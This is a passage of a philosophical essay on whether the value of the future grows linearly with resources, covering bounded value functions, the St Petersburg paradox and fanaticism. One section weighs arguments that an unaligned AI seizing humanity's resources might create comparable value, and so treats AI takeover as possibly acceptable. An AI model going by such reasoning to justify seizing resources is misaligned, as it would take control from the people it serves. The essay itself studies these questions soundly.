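Because q is a ratio, it depends on how efficiently humans would have used the resources as well as on how efficiently their replacement uses them. An AI that uses resources at 0.5% efficiency has a q of 0.5 if humans would have managed 1%, but only 0.01 if they would have managed 50%. For the same reason, q can exceed 1 only if humans would have fallen short of the best use. Fat tails also make the average q hard to guess. If humans would reach 5% efficiency, an unaligned AI with a 95% chance of producing nothing of value and a 5% chance of finding the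 best possible use has an average q of 1.

#### Unaligned AI

Matthew Barnett argued for a high q in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He said unaligned AI systems could be even more utilitarian than humans, because most humans are not utilitarians, consciousness does not seem rare enough to rule out conscious AI systems, and systems that learn from human data will probably share many human moral concepts. The systems would not need to be altruistic, because on a utilitarian view, an AI that uses resources to make itself happy creates as much value as one that creates the same happiness out of kindness. Barnett added that alignment might leave a small human population very rich, which could produce less total welfare than a much larger population of poorer AI systems.

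Ryan Greenblatt, who warned that working in the area might bias him, disagreed in the discussion below Barnett's post. He expects nearly all value to come from agents who deliberately try to create it, and very little to come as a by-product of economic activity. Two agents who want to create good experiences could still disagree about which are best, and by the standards of one, the other might easily achieve a hundred times less per unit of computation, which alone would put q at 0.01. Greenblatt also expects thoughtful humans to converge on similar values after long reflection, but he expects less convergence between himself and AI systems, whose training may leave them with messy and peculiar goals. Humans who stay in control can also still decide to create AI successors with values they endorse.

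Another commenter, Rohin Shah, offered a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts, and that humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. If humans divide resources evenly among their values, yours get a thousandth. An unaligned AI with values drawn at random from the million gives yours a millionth on average, so by your standards q is 0.001. In the model, every other set of values is worthless to you, which exaggerates the gap, and human values will also change over the generations. But it shows why people who know that some humans share their values have reason to expect more from humans than from a random draw.

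Greenblatt's position fits better with fat tails. If people devote 2% of human resources to creating value at 50% efficiency, they achieve 1% of what is possible, and the other 98%, at 0.01% efficiency, adds almost nothing. The question is then whether humans or unaligned AI systems are more likely to include some who aim at the right target. Shah's argument favours humans and a low q for someone who judges by the values they would hold after reflection. Someone who counts all happiness equally, whatever form it takes, has less reason to be confident in that conclusion.

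Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* gives a further reason to think q might be high. Current AI models are nicer, more patient and more honest than most humans, so future systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. The essay concedes that heavier training for economic output could make later systems less nice. It also compares an AI takeover with a takeover by one person or a small group, whereas humanity as a whole would include people with many different values. An AI that seized resources against people's wishes would also be unrepresentative of AI systems, since the nicest ones would presumably not do that.

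Some philosophers have considered values of q well above 1. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) describes a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more well-being from resources than humans can. According to the essay, the paper proposes a compromise that gives such minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Humans would then have a tenth of what they have today after thousandfold growth, and a million times as much after ten-billionfold growth. AI Frontiers treats utilitarianism's preference for super-beneficiaries as a reason to reject it, and recommends weighting each being's welfare by how closely it is connected to oneself. On that view, q is low for almost any AI, however happy. But the possibility of super-beneficiaries does not by itself show that humans should give up their share, because humans who controlled the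 resources could create the same minds. q would exceed 1 only if humans were less willing to create them than the AI systems that replaced humans.

#### Other civilisations

If humanity died out and left no AI successor, aliens might eventually settle the galaxies that humans would have reached. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025) draws on two earlier models of how common space-faring civilisations are. Its best guess is that aliens would claim 84% of the resources humanity would have used, and its conservative estimate is 64%.

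These figures depend on an unusual assumption about how to make decisions. Under *causal decision theory*, people should consider only what their own actions bring about. Under *evidential decision theory*, they should also consider what their choices indicate about the choices of others, including any exact copies of themselves elsewhere in a vast universe. Worlds with more civilisations tend to contain more such copies, so an evidential theorist gives those worlds more weight. A causal theorist gives most weight to worlds where humanity is alone, because humanity can gain the most there. The essay concludes that, under causal decision theory, the idea that others would claim most of the resources is "mostly incorrect".

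The estimate could also be too low, because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth during the one to two billion years that the planet stays habitable. It could be too high if resources decay before anyone else arrives. The estimate is of resources rather than value, so the value lost also depends on q. If others recover 84% of the resources and use them as well as humans would have (q = 1), extinction loses only 16% of the value. The loss is 58% at q = 0.5 and 92% at q = 0.1.

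None of this makes up for resources that an unaligned AI takes, because the AI would occupy the galaxies itself and could keep later arrivals out. If aliens would recover 84% with a q of 0.5 and the AI has a q of 0.01, extinction without a successor eliminates 58% of the value and a complete AI takeover eliminates 99%. The takeover eliminates less value than extinction only if the AI's q is above 0.42.

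## The case that value levels off

If value scales linearly with resources, a single thriving galaxy achieves almost none of the value of the best feasible future. People who cannot believe this have looked for value functions that level off. Some of their arguments start from judgements about gambles or from the mathematics of infinite games, and others start from particular goods such as variety. The arguments support functions of different shapes, not all of which imply that a small share of resources could achieve nearly all the value.

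### A flourishing solar system

In an online discussion in March 2025, MacAskill described a future he called "common-sense eutopia". In it, a very large population lives extremely well, and people can do almost anything they want as long as they harm nobody. Science is complete, war is over and Earth is a natural paradise. But the civilisation never leaves the solar system, and it ends in about five billion years, when the Sun finishes its red giant phase.

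With 10²² stars in reach, a civilisation could grow 10²² times as large as one around a single star. On a linear view, a one in 10²² chance of an ideal society around every star, with extinction otherwise, is at least as good as a guaranteed common-sense eutopia. Those are roughly the odds of winning three lotteries in a row with one ticket each, if each ticket has a one in 20 million chance. MacAskill called this implication the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism.

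MacAskill also offered a milder gamble, to meet the objection that nobody has reliable intuitions about such tiny probabilities. It has a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a common-sense eutopia 20 times the size. On a linear view, this gamble is twice as good as the certainty, but he found choosing it problematic too.

Returns need to diminish only slightly to justify rejecting the milder gamble. If value grew as resources to the power 0.75, a society 20 times larger would be only 9.5 times as valuable, so a 10% chance of it would not be worth the risk. Yet on the same function, a one in 10¹⁶ chance of filling every star would still beat common-sense eutopia. Suppose instead that value grows as the logarithm of resources, and again that people today consume ten times the minimum needed to stay alive. A solar-system civilisation with 10¹³ times today's resources would then achieve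 39% of the value of a civilisation with 10²² times as much as today, so only a better than 39% chance of the larger one would justify the gamble. Because the logarithm has no upper limit, reactions to these two gambles are evidence for steeply diminishing returns but not for a bound. MacAskill suspects that people who adopt a bound for common-sense reasons would set it very low on a cosmic scale, with common-sense eutopia already more than halfway there.

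Others in the discussion doubted that the intuition is about the value of large populations. One suggested that common-sense eutopia appeals because it keeps existing people and their families alive, whereas the gamble will probably kill them. Another compared the case to the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of excellent ones, and thought that logic should override intuition in both cases. MacAskill did not claim to have a satisfactory alternative, since he finds views with diminishing value "really problematic" too.

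People may also be objecting to taking a gamble of this kind, not to ranking it as better. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that someone can accept the ranking and still think the gamble wrong to take, though they find the ranking itself hard to believe, even when the chance of a near-best future is as high as 0.001%. But someone who objects only to imposing a risk of extinction on others has no reason to give up linear value, and should still count losing half the stars as losing half the value.

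### The St Petersburg game

Another argument for a bound comes from a puzzle about gambling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces it to a 1713 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. The chance of winning 2ⁿ dollars is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible prize adds $1 to the expected winnings, which are infinite because there is no largest prize. A player who cared only about expected money would pay any price to play, although three players in four win $4 or less.

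Gabriel Cramer proposed a solution in 1728. He wrote that, to a sensible person, twenty million coins are worth no more than ten million. If the value of a prize is capped at 2²⁴ dollars, about $17 million, a ticket is worth only $25. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, instead measured the value of money by its logarithm. Ignoring the player's existing wealth, that makes a ticket worth $4.

The logarithm solves the puzzle only if the prizes don't grow too quickly. In 1934 Karl Menger showed that faster-growing prizes make the expected value infinite again. For a player who values money logarithmically, prizes of e², e⁴, e⁸ dollars and so on are worth 2, 4, 8 units and so on, just like the prizes in the original puzzle. Prizes can be chosen to produce an infinite expected value for any value function without a ceiling. If there is a ceiling, no gamble can be worth more than it, and the economist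 Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1970 that a rational person's values must be bounded.

Standard decision theory also supports a ceiling on value, through an axiom called *continuity*. If B ranks between A and C, the axiom requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. No such mixture exists if C has infinite value, because any chance of C, however small, makes the mixture better than B. A value function without a ceiling allows gambles of infinite value, so continuity rules it out if the axioms cover gambles with infinitely many possible results. The alternative is to reject continuity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who really faced a St Petersburg game would have a reason to doubt it.

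Linear value causes trouble even for people who accept infinite values. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine Lin, who values money linearly and owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket for a separate St Petersburg game in exchange for hers, and she pays $50 for the ride to collect them. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she could have known in advance that the trip would end this way. Russell and Isaacs blame the preferences that give rise to such gambles, not infinite value itself, so they are not arguing directly for a bound.

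This reasoning doesn't establish how high the ceiling should be. A function that rises in proportion to the number of good lives up to 10¹⁰⁰ and then stays flat would solve the puzzle. The cosmic endowment could never support that many lives, so if humanity kept only 1% of resources, it would still lose 99% of the achievable value on this function.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

The St Petersburg game needs infinitely many possible prizes, but a related problem arises with finitely many. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. Each swap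 looks favourable. But after 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability below one in 10²¹, and so almost certainly dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive properties:

- It is *reckless* if, for any certain good and any tiny probability, some finite prize is large enough that the tiny chance of it is better than the certain good.
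- It is *timid* if there are cases where no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- It is *non-transitive* if A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, a large enough prize can make up for each slight fall in probability. A finite number of these falls can reduce the probability from 1 to any level above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is then better than the certain good at the start, so the theory is reckless.

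A person who values years linearly accepts all 50,000 swaps. Someone with the bounded function 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x is the number of years, stops after three, with a 99.7% chance of a thousand years. Someone who values years logarithmically stops after about a thousand swaps, when the chance of living is down to 37%. The logarithm is still reckless by the definition above, because the devil could offer to square the number of years each time instead of multiplying it by ten. But no physical resources could supply prizes that grow so fast, so a logarithmic view is fairly cautious about any gamble that a civilisation could actually face.

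Timidity also has implausible consequences. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. In a second version, a win has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999, which looks much better. In the next version, a win saves 100,000 or 998 lives with the same probabilities, and so on. After a thousand steps, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. For some numbers like these, anyone who is timid about saving lives must deny that the last raffle is better than the first, although every step looked like a clear improvement.

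A bound on value also causes problems at ordinary probabilities, such as those of a coin toss. Suppose heads gives ten billion happy years, and that this is almost as good as any number of happy years could be. Then raising the number to 10⁸⁰ isn't worth one extra second of misery on tails. A bound can even favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that its glorious past was fabricated. If the past was as good as it seems, total value is already near the limit, and helping everybody alive adds almost nothing. So it might be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the past was fabricated.

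Recklessness leads to St Petersburg problems even if we don't assume that people should maximise expected value. A reckless person also prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas find both options troubling and do not choose between them.

Some people try to avoid the problem by ignoring very small probabilities. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying within the day. But every order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 8 × 10⁶⁷, and one of them always occurs. Beckstead and Thomas fix the idea by giving almost no weight to the best and worst ends of a gamble's range of results. The one in 10²² chance of filling every star then counts for almost nothing, but MacAskill's 10% gamble is unaffected. Somebody who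 combines this approach with linear value also still thinks that losing half of all resources means losing half of the value.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people can set decision theory aside when it leads to bad results, just as humans did without it for most of their history. That is a sensible response to the devil, but it gives up the consistent preferences that let people put a number on a future. Someone who responds this way therefore can't say what fraction of the future's value humanity would lose by losing a given share of resources.

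### Wants, variety and numbers of people

Cramér's explanation for why further resources would add less was that people's wants are limited. This is plausible for food and housing, but less so for open-ended activities. The economist Robert Aumann gave religious experience, mountain climbing and research as examples. Even if each person can have enough, the number of people can grow, in which case total value stays proportional to resources. A small share of resources is nearly as good as all of them only if additional good lives also add less and less value, or none.

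#### Variety

One reason additional lives might add less value is that they would resemble lives that already exist. Most people think it is worse for the last thousand elephants to die than for a population of 1,001,000 to fall by a thousand. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that, if diversity matters, a future of nearly identical lives, each perfected for well-being, might lose almost all its value.

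Valuing variety produces a ceiling only if lives count for much less when they are merely similar to others. If 10²² stars each support 10²⁵ simulated minds, there are 10⁴⁷ minds at a time. Lives that can differ in 160 yes-or-no respects come in about 10⁴⁸ kinds, so no two of those minds would have to be the same. A defender of variety therefore has to say how similar lives must be before they count for less. A person with a near-duplicate in another galaxy might also ask why that should make her own happiness less important.

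#### Variable-value theories

Other theories make the number of people matter directly. On *variable-value* theories, which Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng developed in the 1980s, additional good lives add a lot to a small population and little to a large one. Such a theory behaves like the sum of well-being when there are few people and like the average when there are many. In a formula that Ng discussed, the value of a population is

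average well-being × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

where n is the number of people and k is slightly below 1. The sum in brackets can never exceed 1/(1 − k). If k is one trillionth below 1, the limit is a trillion, and the formula gives these results:

| Population | Sum in brackets, as a share of its limit | Weight of one person's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 1% | 0.995 |
| 10¹² | 63% | 0.63 |
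| 10¹³ | 99.995% | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 100% | 0.001 |

If all available resources could support 10¹⁵ people and humans kept 1% of those resources, the population would be 10¹³ and only 0.005% of the value would be lost, assuming average well-being stayed the same. But if one person's well-being could grow in proportion to resources, a society could raise the average without limit by giving everything to that person, and value would again be proportional to resources. So under a variable-value theory, a small share of resources provides nearly all the value only if individual well-being also levels off.

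One participant in the 2025 discussion asked who is worth less than the others if value is not a simple sum. Under Ng's formula nobody is, because the figures in the last column of the table apply equally to everyone, whenever they are born. But the formula implies that curing one person's chronic pain does a thousandth as much good in a population of 10¹⁵ as in a very small one, and it is hard to see why the existence of strangers should make the pain less important. It is also hard to say where the limit should be. Another participant thought it would be strange if it were 10¹² people and no more.

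In a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Petra Kosonen raised a further objection, which applies to any bounded function of total well-being. Suppose two people can each have 10 units of well-being for certain, or a coin toss can give both of them 21 units or both of them nothing. The coin toss gives each person 10.5 units on average, so by that measure it is better for both. Now let value be T/(T + 20), where T is the total. The certain option scores 0.5 and the coin toss averages 0.34, so the function gives a higher score to the option that is worse for each person. A defender can reply that catastrophes which strike everyone at once are worse than the sum of the individual losses. That reply implies that the value of an outcome depends on more than the sum of what it is worth to each person.

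#### Priority for existing people

Caring mainly about people already alive is probably the simplest way to conclude that 1% is enough, because it requires no formula for population size. One per cent of 10²² stars would give each of the 8.3 billion people alive today about 12 billion stars, and even someone with very expensive tastes might struggle to notice the missing 99%. This view also fits the suggestion that common-sense eutopia appeals because it protects existing people. However, it gives happy future generations little or no weight. If everyone alive today could have a long and excellent life, there would be hardly any reason, on this view, to regret that nobody came after them.

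### Dependence on remote places and times

If value levels off as the universe's total good grows, the worth of helping someone here depends on what exists elsewhere, which violates separability. Beckstead and Thomas say it is implausible that ending extreme poverty would be trivial just because many great things happened long ago in remote galaxies. Philosophers have made a similar objection to judging outcomes by average well-being, since the choice between two policies today could then depend on whether an extra million people thrived in ancient Egypt.

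The problem extends beyond bounded functions to every timid theory. Suppose a distant galaxy will contain n happy people with probability p and otherwise none, whatever humans do. Humans can either create N people here in exactly the cases where the distant people exist, or create only n people in some of the cases where the galaxy is empty, with a much smaller probability q. Let N be a trillion times n, and p a trillion times q. If n people already bring the universe's value to within less than a trillionth of the upper limit, adding N more achieves almost nothing, and the tiny chance of preventing an empty universe is worth more, even though the first option looks far better. For any timid theory, some numbers of this kind make the first option no better than the second.

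In reply, Jeffrey Russell (2021) shows in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that people who care only about the number of happy lives cannot consistently ignore distant galaxies in every case. In his proof, lottery W has St Petersburg probabilities. It creates 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one fewer life in each outcome, so W is better than either. If distant events make no difference, then W here and a copy of W far away must be better than X here and Y far away.

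An extra coin now decides how X and Y turn out. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. On tails, they swap. This gives X and Y the probabilities they should have, but together they always create as many lives as the two copies of W. The two pairs are therefore equally good, although one was supposed to be better.

This weakens the objection to bounded views, because believers in linear value can't claim that distant events never matter. But the two positions still aren't equal, since Russell's proof needs lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. When the number of outcomes is finite, a linear view can ignore distant galaxies without contradiction, while bounded views of the whole universe have the problem even in simple cases. Russell leaves open whether there is good reason to trust the principle in finite cases once it has failed in general.

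He also describes a bounded view that avoids the problem. Each galaxy's value has its own upper limit, and the value of the whole is the sum over the galaxies, so what happens in one galaxy never affects the value of improving another. The drawback is that no improvement to a nearly perfect galaxy can make up for a large loss elsewhere. On this view, the value lost also depends on how a loss of resources is spread. If 20 billion galaxies have the same limit and humanity loses a tenth of them, it loses a tenth of the value, as on a linear view. If it instead loses a tenth of the resources in every galaxy, it might lose almost no value.

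Another response is to take a difference-making view and count only what humanity can affect. Distant elephants would then be irrelevant to whether Earth's last thousand are worth saving. But what people can affect changes as they move, so a traveller who left Earth for good might have to value the same thousand elephants differently on arrival.

### Ethical bounds and physical limits

Physics also limits how much value anyone can create. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, start with economic growth. At 2% a year, world output would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times larger in 100,000 years. In that time humans could not get much beyond the Milky Way, and turning its entire mass into people would make about 4 × 10⁴⁰ of them. Even if each produced as much as the whole world does today, growth over the period would average only 0.1% a year. Over longer periods, the volume humans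 can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than growth at any constant percentage rate.

Sandberg and Manheim extend the argument to value in general. A finite region can store only a finite amount of information, at most about 10¹³⁴ bits for the Milky Way. They assume that value depends either on the physical state of the world or on what physical minds can conceive. They conclude that no decision can have infinite value unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways.

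If the prizes in the St Petersburg game are lives and physical limits cap the largest prize at 4 × 10⁴⁰, a ticket is worth only about 136 lives, even on a linear view. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a similar point about money when he said that anyone who offers the game is lying about how much money they have. But Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that the expected value is still infinite for anyone who thinks there is any chance the offer is genuine. Sandberg and Manheim do not claim that the probability of unlimited value is zero.

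Under an ethical bound, extra resources stop adding much value while plenty of them remain, whereas a physical limit is only the point where the resources run out, and value can be proportional to resources all the way there. If the Milky Way can hold at most 4 × 10⁴⁰ good lives, 1% of it can hold 4 × 10³⁸, so keeping only that 1% means that the other 99% of the lives never exist. For 1% of the cosmic endowment to be nearly as valuable as all of it, value has to level off before a civilisation has used 10²⁰ stars, and the physical limit is no reason to think that it does.

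## Checking whether a bounded view behaves like a linear one

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that nearly all plausible bounded views are "fussy", meaning that few of the futures humanity might reach come close to the best one. Their argument suggests checking what a view's bound applies to, how high the bound is, and how the view combines good things with bad ones before inferring from the bound that a small share of resources is enough.

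### What the bound applies to

The ceiling could apply to the value of the whole universe or only to the difference that humanity makes to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the whole universe is the more natural choice. But they also think it very likely that the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, in which case humanity can change the total value only slightly. A short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so they conclude that value would in practice be linear in humanity's resources.

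The function f(x) = x/(x + K) shows how this works. Here x is the total amount of good in the universe, the limit is 1, and K is the amount of good that gets halfway to the limit. If B units of good exist whatever humans do and humans add x more, the gain is

f(B + x) − f(B) = K/(B + K) × x/(x + K + B)

The first factor doesn't depend on what humans do. The second has the same form as the original function, with K + B in place of K, so a large background changes the curve's shape in the same way as a much higher ceiling would.

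The argument fails for another common bounded function, f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/K). In this case

f(B + x) − f(B) = e^(−B/K) × (1 − e^(−x/K))

and the background only multiplies every gain by the same number. The table assumes that K is 1 and that humanity could add 100 units of good with all the resources. It shows how much of the possible gain humanity gets from a smaller share.

| Background (B) | x/(x + K), half the resources | x/(x + K), 1% | Exponential, half the resources | Exponential, 1% |
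|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 50.5% | 100% | 63% |
| 100 | 67% | 2.0% | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 50.2% | 1.0% | 100% | 63% |

A curve is nearly straight over an interval only if its slope barely changes there. For x/(x + K), adding 100 units to a background of 10,000 lowers the slope by 2%. For the exponential function, every additional 0.69 units halves the slope, however large the background is. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that a large background makes bounded views act like linear ones, but the argument fails for the essay's own example of a bounded function, the hyperbolic tangent, because it approaches its limit exponentially.

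But the exponential function is hard to justify as a view about the whole universe. It implies that the 10,001st unit of good is worth 2.7 times as much as the 10,002nd, and it is not obvious why anyone who cares about the total should think so.

Uncertainty about the background is a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the background is 10,000 and a 1% chance that nothing good exists elsewhere. On x/(x + K), humanity can add 0.99 to the value of an empty universe but only about a millionth to the value of a full one. The empty case dominates the average, so half the resources bring 99% of the expected gain. Even if alien civilisations are very likely, the chance that humanity is alone would have to be well below one in a million in this example for value to be roughly linear.

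#### Averages and large populations

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) proves related results for theories on which value is not a sum over individual lives. Many of these theories rank options in the same way as some additive theory once the background population is large enough. The simplest case is the theory that value is average well-being. Adding n people with well-being w to N people whose average is c raises the average by n(w − c)/(N + n). If N is much larger than n, the increase is almost proportional to n, as it would be on a critical-level view with a threshold of c.

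Variable-value theories behave the same way. Under Ng's formula with a limit of a trillion, a fall in the human population from 10¹⁵ to 10¹³ removes almost no value if nobody else exists. But if 10¹⁷ people live elsewhere with an average well-being of 1, and each human has a well-being of 2, the same fall removes 99% of the value humans could have added.

Tarsney and Thomas also found an exception. One egalitarian theory orders people from worst off to best off and gives each person's well-being a fixed fraction of the weight given to the previous person's, so the weights shrink much as the slope of the exponential function does. This theory never becomes additive. With enough background people at level 100, it ranks adding two lives at level 99 above adding one at 98 and one at 1,000.

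The size of the real background depends mostly on how much alien life there is. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming that 100 billion are alive at a time and that a tenth die each year. That is far more than the number of humans alive today, but it is negligible compared with the 10⁵² lives that Bostrom has estimated a civilisation spread across the stars could support.

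The universe is at least 154 times as large as the region humans could reach. If the rest of it holds as much good per galaxy as humanity could create, then on x/(x + K), keeping half the resources gives about 50.2% of the gain from keeping them all. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this larger background, and say the average alien life could be very good, very bad or anything in between. If good and bad elsewhere roughly cancelled out, a function of the net total would be as curved as in an empty universe.

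### Counting only what humanity adds

One way to keep remote galaxies out of the calculation is to count only the places and times that people can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that people who share this approach can work against each other. In their example, A and B each want the highest average well-being in the part of the future they can affect. A chooses first and creates either one person with well-being 0, who will be dead by the time B chooses, or one person with well-being −1, who will live later. B then creates either three people with well-being 5 or one person with well-being 6.

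If A creates the person at 0, B ignores that life as past and creates the one person at 6, which gives an average of 3 by A's count. If A creates the person at −1, B creates the three people at 5, because they raise the average more, and A's average is 3.5. A therefore creates the person at −1, although both A and B would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three at 5.

A difference-making view instead subtracts what would have existed without humanity and applies the ceiling to the remainder, so the background no longer affects the shape of the curve. But Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues showed in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that people who are risk-averse about the difference they make can prefer options that are worse for the world. Greaves and colleagues had in mind donors who spread money across several charities for fear of achieving nothing. Moorhouse and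 MacAskill point out that difference-making views with a ceiling have the same problem.

Suppose one coin flip determines both how well a distant civilisation does and how well humanity's plans turn out. The table gives the total good in the universe, with humanity's contribution in brackets.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Plan A | 20 (10) | 10 (10) |
| Plan B | 10 (0) | 21 (21) |

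Plan A leads to totals of 10 and 20 with equal probability, and Plan B leads to 10 and 21. Plan B *stochastically dominates* Plan A, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any given total and more likely to reach some totals. Yet if the value of a contribution d is d/(d + 10), Plan A scores 0.5 and Plan B scores 0.34. Plan B would score less than 0.5 even if its total on tails were 21 trillion.

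One reply is that Plan B does not beat Plan A on every coin result, since Plan A gives 20 rather than 10 on heads. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, suggests that only *statewise* dominance might matter. One option statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state and better in some. A single difference-maker never chooses a statewise dominated option.

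People who each maximize the value of their own contribution can together choose a worse outcome than one they could have guaranteed. Greaves and colleagues imagine two such people, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to half a life. Each risky project has an even chance of saving four lives or none, and if both people choose one, exactly one succeeds. If each person values a contribution d at d/(d + 2), the safe project is worth 0.43 and the risky one 0.33 in expectation. Both people therefore choose the safe project and achieve the equivalent of three lives saved, when the two risky projects would have saved four for certain.

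The two people could avoid this by caring about the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should then be those two rather than everyone. If "everyone" includes other civilisations, the ceiling again applies to much more than humanity's contribution.

St Jules also describes a way to satisfy the stronger test, which is to list each option's possible totals from worst to best before subtracting. Doing nothing gives 0 and 10, Plan A gives 10 and 20, and Plan B gives 10 and 21. The differences from doing nothing are 10 and 10 for Plan A and 10 and 11 for Plan B, so Plan B wins. But this calculation requires the possible totals for the whole universe, including lives that nobody here can affect. St Jules notes that leaving those lives out would bring back the violations of stochastic dominance.

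The remaining option is to accept the violations. Greaves and colleagues claim that difference-making preferences are not purely benevolent, but they don't claim that such preferences are always wrong. People might have them because they want their lives to be meaningful, and someone could similarly want human history to amount to something. That wish is understandable, but it isn't a judgement about how good the universe is.

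### How high the bound is

Even if the ceiling applies only to humanity's contribution, it may be too high to matter. Suppose humans can do good in proportion to the number of stars they use, and the value of that good is x/(x + K), where x is now the number of stars. The table shows how much of the achievable value humanity gets from part of the 10²² stars.

| Stars needed to get halfway to the limit (K) | Value from half the stars | Value from 1% |
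|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 50.2% | 1.0% |
| 10²² | 67% | 2.0% |
| 10²⁰ | 99% | 50.5% |
| 10¹⁸ | 99.99% | 99% |

For 1% of the stars to provide 90% of the achievable value, K must be at most about 10¹⁹ stars, or 1/890 of the total. If humans could reach only 10¹⁸ stars, the limit would fall to about 10¹⁵.

A view that puts common-sense eutopia more than halfway to the ceiling has a K below one star and easily passes this test, but a bound adopted only to solve the St Petersburg puzzle could be far too high to pass. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that someone who raises the bound to escape other difficulties gives up the intuition about common-sense eutopia that made a bounded view attractive.

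### How goods and bads combine

Most futures would contain some bad things, such as lives full of suffering. A bounded view can use *separate aggregation*, which totals the goods and the bads separately, applies the function to each total, and subtracts the result for the bads from the result for the goods. Or it can use *joint aggregation*, which subtracts the bads from the goods first and applies the function to the difference.

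Suppose f(x) = x/(x + 1), and one future has ten units of good and one of bad, while a second has five units of good and no bad. Separate aggregation applies f to the good and the bad before subtracting, so the first future scores 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the second scores 0.83, which makes the second better. Joint aggregation applies f to the net amount, so the first future, with nine net units, scores 0.90 and is better than the second, which still scores 0.83. Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation more natural.

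#### Separate aggregation

If K is one star's worth of good, common-sense eutopia scores 0.5. A civilisation that fills all 10²² stars but devotes one star's worth of resources to bads scores almost 1 for its goods and loses 0.5 for its bads, so one part in 10²² of its resources cancels half the value. If common-sense eutopia scores 0.8 instead, the same bads cancel 80%. For comparison, one part in 10²² of the world's present wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

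Separate aggregation can also make a larger share worse than a smaller one. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, K is 1, and humans always turn 99% of what they hold into goods and 1% into bads. With all 1,000 units, they produce 990 goods and ten bads and score 0.09. With ten units, they produce 9.9 goods and 0.1 bads and score 0.82. The goods are already close to their ceiling with ten units, so the extra units increase the disvalue of the bads much more than the value of the goods. On this view, 1% of the resources is more than enough, and the priority is to eliminate the last traces of suffering.

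The badness of bads may have no limit. If it has one, a world with a million bads and no goods is already close to the worst possible, so it would be worth adding a trillion more bads to gain a single unit of good. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard that as clearly wrong. But if badness is proportional to the amount of bads, one star's worth of them could cancel the value of the entire endowment, and two could make the future worse than extinction.

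#### Joint aggregation

Under joint aggregation, a few bads do little damage. In the example with 1,000 units, keeping everything scores 0.999 and keeping 1% scores 0.91. Of the bounded views they discuss, Moorhouse and MacAskill think only those that combine joint aggregation with a low ceiling on humanity's contribution are probably not fussy.

Applying the bound to the net total has a strange consequence when there are many goods and many bads. Suppose that a million galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of misery. The net total is zero, so the future is no better than extinction. If K is one star's worth, adding one common-sense eutopia around a single star raises the score to 0.5, halfway to the best possible future. A linear view also implies that the happiness cancels the misery, which many people would reject, but it doesn't imply that one more star could make such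 a universe excellent.

The same sensitivity appears when humans share resources with an unaligned AI. Suppose humans hold ten of the 1,000 units and use them perfectly, while the AI turns a small fraction of its 990 units into suffering and creates nothing of value with the rest. Assume that a net loss counts as much as an equal net gain.

| Share of the AI's resources that causes suffering | Net total | Score |
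|---|---|---|
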